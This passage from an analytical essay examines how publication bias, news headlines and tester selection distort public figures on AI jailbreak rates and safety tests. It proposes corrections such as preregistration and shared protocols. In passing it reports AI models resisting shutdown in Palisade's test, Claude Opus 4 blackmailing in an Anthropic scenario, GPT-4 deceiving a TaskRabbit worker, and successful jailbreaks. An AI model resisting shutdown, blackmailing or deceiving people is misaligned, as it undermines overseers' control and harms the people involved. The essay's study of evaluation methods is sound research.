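Readers needed to know the number of runs behind Palisade's shutdown results, whether the model had been told to allow shutdown, and, later, what happened when Google DeepMind rewrote the instruction. Xataka On gave the number of runs and separate rates with and without the instruction in its article, but announced in the headline that OpenAI had "just demonstrated" that AI systems no longer obey unconditionally. Palisade, not OpenAI, had run the test, and every model in that first round had allowed the shutdown in at least 88 per cent of runs when told to. The headline alone would have misled readers about both the tester and the result, though the whole article would have left them fairly well informed.

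The first news stories could not have mentioned Google DeepMind's re-run, because it came later. Such a re-run can correct the public record only if news outlets return to the subject, and the headline "model complies in all 1,000 runs" is unlikely to attract many readers. The delay can mislead even careful readers, because an article that was accurate when published stays online without the later result.

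### Filtering and feedback

The news media's choice of which findings to cover would distort what the public sees even if every tester were neutral. It can also change what testers do once they learn which results get covered.

Suppose ten testers examine the same model. Each can run a gentle test, which gives a success rate of 10 per cent, or a hard one, which gives 70 per cent. Newspapers report only the hard results. In the first year the testers choose without thinking about publicity, and five run each test. The average across all ten reports is 40 per cent, but the figure in the newspapers is 70. In the second year, four of the testers who ran the gentle test switch to the hard one because nobody wrote about their work. The average rises to 64 per cent, while the newspaper figure stays at 70.

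Someone who follows only the news would notice no change between the two years. A reader could undo the filtering in the first year by collecting all ten reports, but not in the second, because four of the gentle tests never took place. Nobody lied in either year, and the hard test may be sound.

Two cases offer some evidence of this feedback. Cisco opened its post with the week's headlines about R1 and said it ran the test because there had been little discussion of the model's security, so news coverage probably affected at least its choice of subject. Palisade listed its press coverage when it asked donors for money, so it has a financial reason to notice which studies get covered. Neither case proves that anyone chose a harsher test or stronger wording to please reporters.

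The health studies suggest that stronger words might not have helped much anyway. But a university press officer has to work with whatever the scientists found, whereas an AI tester can choose a famous model and a test that it will probably fail. If publicity affects testers, it probably affects what they choose to test more than how they word their findings. Testers who believe that reporters cover only alarming results may also be pushed toward such results, even if that belief is false.

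### Alarming passages in developers' own reports

Reporters and video makers look for striking material in developers' reports as well. The blackmail results for Claude Opus 4 came from a study by Anthropic, which also warned that the scenario was artificial, but a warning like that does not fit in a title. Drew Spartz's video about an Anthropic blackmail experiment drew its large audience only after he put "murder" in the title. One video is much weaker evidence than Upworthy's experiments, because its audience might have grown anyway, but a creator who has had that experience will probably remember it.

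Similarly, people often retold the TaskRabbit story from OpenAI's GPT-4 report without mentioning the researcher's help. In both cases the alarming claim came from the developer, and the retelling made the developer's testing sound more damning than the original report did. Someone who knew Anthropic's work only from the title of Spartz's video would have no reason to suspect the company of playing down its models' faults.

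News coverage can shrink or widen the apparent gap between outsiders' results and those of pre-release testers, even when every figure it reports is accurate. Suppose both groups run the same four tests. The pre-release report gives success rates of 5, 5, 10 and 60 per cent, and an outsider's report gives 20, 30, 40 and 70. The average gap is 20 points. A newspaper that takes the worst figure from each report will show a gap of 10 points, 60 against 70. One that takes the reassuring 5 per cent from the developer's launch announcement and the 70 from the outsider will show a gap of 65.

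Readers can avoid this problem by going back to the two reports and comparing them test by test. The original documents also usually include details that headlines omit, such as Llama's bar in Cisco's chart or the instruction in Palisade's test. But reading them can't make up for tests that were never run or dull results that were never published.

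## How large can the bias be, and can it be corrected?

Selective publication can make honest insiders look lenient even if no tester on either side is biased. A simple model with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be.

Suppose ten unaffiliated testers each design a sound test of the same model. The average success rate across all such tests is 30 per cent, taken here as the true rate. Individual results follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so about two-thirds of testers get between 15 and 45 per cent. An access-dependent tester has already honestly reported 30 per cent.

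If the public hears only about the highest of the ten results, the figure it hears will average about 53 per cent, because the largest of ten draws from a bell curve lies an average of 1.54 standard deviations above the mean (30 + 1.54 × 15 = 53). The honest insider then appears to have softened its finding by 23 points.

The size of the illusion depends on the number of testers and on how widely their results scatter:

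| Number of outside testers | Average highest result, spread of 15 points | Apparent softening | Average highest result, spread of 5 points | Apparent softening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 3 | 43% | 13 | 34% | 4 |
| 5 | 47% | 17 | 36% | 6 |
| 10 | 53% | 23 | 38% | 8 |
| 20 | 58% | 28 | 39% | 9 |

Testers might instead publish every result above some threshold. If the threshold is 37.5 per cent, about three of the ten results will pass it, and their average will be about 47 per cent. This filter adds less bias than the other one, but it may mislead readers more, because three separate reports of similarly high rates look like independent confirmation.

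A spread of 15 points is reasonable for testers who choose their own attacks. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, success rates against GPT-5.1 ranged from 0 to 94 per cent depending on the attack. The estimate may still overstate the bias, since testers who use the same tools will get similar results, and ten of them may add no more variety than three or four independent testers. The highest figure also has a legitimate use, because a criminal who could choose among ten attacks would pick the best one, but it isn't a fair standard for judging an insider who ran one test.

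### Working back from the published figure

A reader who knew that ten people had tested the model, and that their results had a spread of 15 points, could subtract 23 points from the published 53 per cent to estimate a true rate of 30 per cent. Readers rarely know the number of testers or the spread. With the same spread, the estimate would be about 40 per cent if there were only three testers and about 25 per cent if there were 20. The highest result also varies by about 9 points between groups of ten, so even the right correction could be off by that much.

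Medicine has the same problem, because researchers are more likely to publish a trial that finds an effect. Statisticians have developed several ways to correct for this in a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. Many start from a funnel plot, a graph of each study's result against its precision. Results from small studies scatter widely and those from large studies cluster near the true value, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If one side of the wide end is empty, some small studies are probably missing.

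*Testing for Publication Bias in Diagnostic Meta-Analysis* (2022) describes trim and fill, a method that estimates how many studies are missing from the funnel plot and corrects the average accordingly. Another method, PEESE, fits a curve through the published results to predict what a perfectly precise study would have found. Selection models assume that a study's chance of publication depends on its result, and estimate that chance together with the true effect.

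These methods can disagree even with plenty of data. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) found an uncorrected average effect of −0.140. A selection model gave an estimate considerably closer to that average than PEESE did, and a test based on the selection model found no clear sign of publication bias. The estimated size of the bias therefore depended on the method. *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) reports that such conflicts are common, and that two of the methods work reasonably well when publication follows a rigid rule and all studies measure the same effect, but poorly under more realistic conditions.

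All these methods are hard to apply to jailbreak reports, because there are usually only a few on any one model. Suppose a model has had one very large test and three small ones, and all three small tests gave higher rates than the large one. The funnel plot would look lopsided, but if the large test is right, chance alone would produce this pattern one time in eight.

More reports would not solve the problem, because results differ mainly for reasons unrelated to test size. With 50 requests and a true rate of 30 per cent, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If the total standard deviation is 15 points, differences in attacks, judges and settings must contribute about 13.5, since 6.5² + 13.5² is roughly 15². A test with 1,000 requests would reduce the contribution from chance to 1.4 points but still leave a total of 13.6. The plot would look more like a column than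 a funnel because results from large tests would scatter almost as widely as those from small ones.

Testers can also adjust a test until it gives the result they want, which researchers call p-hacking when the aim is statistical significance. *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* (2019) argues that selection models capture unpublished studies almost perfectly but that p-hacking is much harder to model. A vendor that tries three judges and reports the one with the highest count does something similar, and its unused results leave no gap in a funnel plot.

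The judge's mistakes are easier to correct. If people label a sample of the model's answers, they can estimate the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and then

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues of two equally safe models that scored 0.46 and 0.60, the correction gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for the first and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for the second, so the apparent difference disappears. The correction needs separate labels for each model, and preferably for each attack, because the judge's error rates vary. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers publish these rates, and warn that outsiders often can't repair a flawed comparison unless the testers kept very detailed records. They had to run new experiments for their own paper because the existing records were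 not enough.

### When one success is enough

Selection matters much less for an existence proof. If a developer claims that no universal jailbreak of its model is possible, one reproduced example refutes the claim, even if the finder sells guardrails and 19 other testers tried and failed.

According to Kaur, if a procedure wrongly reports success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model can produce the harmful output by 1/ε. If ε is 1 per cent, someone who started with odds of 1 to 4 should end with odds of 25 to 1.

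Reproducing findings is important because selection can still make false claims public. If a model has no universal jailbreak and 20 testers each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly thinking they have found one, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of them will announce one. If a second tester with the same error rate also had to confirm each claim, and the two testers' errors were independent, the chance would fall to 0.2 per cent.

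One harmful answer shows that a model can fail, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model fails. Kaur compares two possible rates of harmful answers, 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, for a model that has answered 520 harmful requests. The expected number of harmful answers is about five at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. If testers find exactly one, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about seven, although a journalist could truthfully write in a headline that the model had failed.

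A reproduced jailbreak is also weak evidence that earlier testers hid something. Suppose a universal jailbreak exists and each tester has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. An honest insider will miss it 90 per cent of the time, and at least one of 20 outsiders will find it 88 per cent of the time. There is therefore a 79 per cent chance that the insider misses it before release and an outsider finds it afterwards, which makes this the most likely outcome.

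An insider who would conceal any discovery always reports finding nothing. An honest insider with a 10 per cent chance of finding the jailbreak reports finding nothing 90 per cent of the time, so the concealer is only about 1.1 times as likely to give a clean report. If insiders had a 90 per cent chance of finding the jailbreak, the concealer would be ten times as likely to give one, and suspicion would be much more reasonable.

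Whether to suspect an insider thus depends heavily on how good its test was. Kaur suggests measuring this with a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. If the insider's procedure brings out that ability in nine attempts out of ten, failing to bring it out in a new model is meaningful evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such reference models but that almost none report this success rate.

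### Using other models as a control

Another way to estimate softening is to measure how far outsiders' figures exceed a neutral tester's on models that had no pre-release testers. Those models had no insiders to soften findings, so the excess must come from the outsiders' choices, selection or differences in measurement. Subtracting it from the gap between outsiders' and insiders' figures on the model in question leaves an estimate of softening.

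In an invented example, outsiders report 65 per cent for the control models and a neutral re-run gives 40, an excess of 25 points. For the model in question, outsiders report 55 per cent and insiders report 20. If the outsiders' excess is the same for both, a neutral tester would have got 55 − 25 = 30 per cent for the model in question. The insiders' figure is 10 points lower, which may be because they softened their result, used an easier test or tested an earlier version of the model.

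The assumption of equal excess fails if a famous model attracts more testers. Suppose five testers examined each control model, the spread is again 15 points, and the public hears only about the highest result. Selection then accounts for 17.4 of the 25 points, and harder attacks or lenient judges account for the other 7.6. If 20 testers examine the famous model, selection alone adds 28 points, 10.6 more than with five. With the same 7.6 points from other causes, the expected excess is 35.6, slightly more than the whole gap of 35. The larger number of testers is therefore enough to explain the apparent softening, without any other change in behaviour.

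A model's weakness can cause the opposite error, making the outsiders' bias look too small. This makes DeepSeek R1 a poor control, even though METR tested it without the company's involvement. The updated R1 complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests in CAISI's test, so no outsider could report a figure more than 6 points higher. Suppose outsiders and insiders differed by 35 points on a well-defended model. Anyone who subtracted 6 points for the outsiders' bias would attribute the other 29 to the insiders, although the outsiders' excess on that model might be much larger than 6.

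The estimate is also imprecise because it combines four measurements. With 100 requests per measurement, each would have a standard error of about 5 points. If the errors are independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 10 points, and the 95 per cent interval for the estimated softening of 10 points would run from about −10 to 30.

Comparing the same testers' results on both models would remove the effect of fame, provided that they publish both. This is possible when a company tests several models at once, as Cisco did with R1 and five others. Testing several models also helps to show whether an attack's success rate differs between them. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that draws harmful output from unsafe models 90 per cent of the time and from acceptable ones 85 per cent. Despite the procedure's high success rate, one success raises the odds that a model is unsafe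 by only about 6 per cent.

### Registering a test before the model exists

Preventing bias is easier than correcting for it later. Many researchers in medicine and psychology preregister their studies, publishing the plan before collecting data so that they can't change it to suit the results. Preregistration works less well for tests of a released AI model, because a tester can privately try different versions of a test and then register one that gives the desired answer.

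*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way around this. The researcher registers a complete plan, including the prompts, settings and rules for counting answers, and then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards. The researcher cannot tune the test to that model because it is not yet available when the plan is registered.

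They tried the idea on two tasks in which a language model labels text and the right answer is known. One was to spot AI-written peer reviews among 100 reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share was presumably zero. The other was to say which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, where the answer should be the later day half the time. They ran 11 versions of each task on models from four companies and looked for false results. When they reran the versions that gave one on the next model to come out, the false result disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

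Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment in March 2026. Seven versions had given false results on the last model released before then, but only one of them did on the next model. The method did not noticeably reduce the chance of detecting real effects in the diary task. The average wait for a new model was 14.5 days.

Security vendors could easily register their test plans in advance, since they already plan to test each major release. SPLX could have registered its attacks, system prompts, judge and category weights before OpenAI released GPT-5. That would have ruled out any suspicion that it chose them after seeing the scores. To stop OpenAI from preparing for the attacks, SPLX could have given a sealed copy of the plan to a third party.

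Registration would not stop a tester from choosing a hard attack. The false results in the labelling tasks were quirks of particular models, whereas a jailbreak that works on one model may also work on the next. A tester could also register a plan and then not publish a dull result. But the registry would show that the test had been planned, so readers could count the missing results, which they need to do to correct for selection.

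Some researchers have started to preregister their tests. *Lessons from a Chimp* notes that a few papers on scheming preregistered parts of their analysis, and *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a preregistration protocol for AI evaluations. Preregistration still seems rare. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected public records on 635 AI benchmarks and found no links to preregistrations, though some may exist without a link.

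### Publishing the failures

If all ten testers in the invented model published their results, readers could take the average without needing a statistical correction. That average would be 30 per cent, with a standard error of about 5 points.

The case for such a rule is clearest on leaderboards, where developers have selected results in their own favour. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The researchers showed mathematically that the best of several scores tends to be too high. They then submitted their own entries and found that entering identical or nearly identical models repeatedly could produce a higher score.

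Some of this evidence came from Cohere, which had an interest in exposing its rivals' advantage because its own models compete on the same leaderboard. The mathematical point holds regardless. The proposed remedy is to stop anyone from withdrawing a score after submitting a model.

A leaderboard's operator can enforce that rule because it handles every score, but nobody can enforce it for security companies' blog posts. Bug bounties come closest, because a developer that pays outsiders to attack its model can report how many hours they spent and how many of them failed, as Anthropic partly did for Fable 5. But the developer then decides what to report, and it has its own reason to emphasise the failures.

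### One protocol for both sides

If insiders and outsiders ran the same test, most of the difference in measurement between them would disappear. A shared protocol would also shrink the selection effect by leaving testers fewer choices. In the invented model, cutting the spread of results from 15 points to 5 lowers the highest of ten results, on average, from 53 per cent to 38, even if the public still hears only about that result.

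Ten governments and government bodies, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, have begun to agree on common methods. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells outside evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, to record every change to the protocol and its effect on the results, and to check automated grading against human judgement. It says testers should always score answers the same way when they compare models, but may adapt their prompts to each model if they want to know the most it can do.

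That distinction would suit jailbreak tests well. Both sides could use the same judge, list of requests and limit on attempts, while outsiders could still invent attacks. But the guidance explicitly excludes red-teaming, tests of agents and tests of how models tend to behave. These tests cause most of the disputes between insiders and outsiders.

One drawback of a fixed protocol is that developers can train their models to pass it. SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers before release, keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares the results with those on its other tasks. If a model does much better on the tasks that others have seen, it may have learned the test. A shared protocol can also cause every tester to miss the same weakness. If ten testers all use an attack that the developer has blocked, they will agree on a success rate near zero, and all ten will underestimate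 what a more inventive attacker could do.

### Disclosure and money

Most proposals to make testers independent are meant to prevent leniency. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Under rules that address the same worry, SecureBio discloses in every public report whether a developer paid for the work, refuses any payment that depends on the results, and does not let developers remove unfavourable findings.

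Some proposed rules could also restrain exaggeration. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to declare any potential conflict of interest, which would include selling protection against the faults they report. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public registers of such conflicts, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and limits on what else an auditor may sell. A ban on selling guardrails would remove a security vendor's main motive for raising alarm. But a developer can impose such terms only on auditors it has agreements with, not on unaffiliated testers.

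Disclosing conflicts of interest would have helped readers of the news articles on Cisco's test, but it does not correct for selection among neutral testers. All ten testers in the invented model could truthfully declare no conflicts of interest, and the published figure would still be 23 points too high.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers, starting with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, pay into a common fund for outside assessments so that evaluators depend less on any one company. Such a fund could also pay for re-testing alarming claims, which few people have a commercial reason to do. The money would still come from developers, so the fund would need to choose which claims to re-test without their influence, because re-testing only claims that embarrassed its donors would create another selection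 effect.

### What a re-run has to change

Independent re-runs are scarce. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on making AI systems safe and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. One person classified the papers, and a sample this small is consistent with as many as 28 per cent of such papers citing one. Reuel and colleagues examined a much larger collection of mostly general benchmarks and found that 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party.

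Missing details make results difficult to re-run. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat them, such as the temperature. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 16.6 per cent of these settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Outsiders' results were therefore somewhat easier to check than developers'.

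A re-run can also confirm a number without showing that it is typical. Thomas and colleagues point out that a tuned result may look reproducible, because anyone who repeats the same set-up on the same model will probably get a similar answer. In the invented model, suppose the tester who got 53 per cent used 50 requests. Someone who repeats the test with 50 new requests but the same attack and judge should expect about 49 per cent, because changing the requests removes only the luck in choosing them, while someone who designs a fresh test should expect 30 per cent.

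Repeating a test exactly can expose invented data, faulty records and chance results, while re-running it with a new design shows how far the finding depends on the original tester's choices. CAISI's new test of DeepSeek's models supported Cisco's main finding, whereas Google DeepMind's shutdown test showed that Palisade's result depended heavily on the wording of the instruction.
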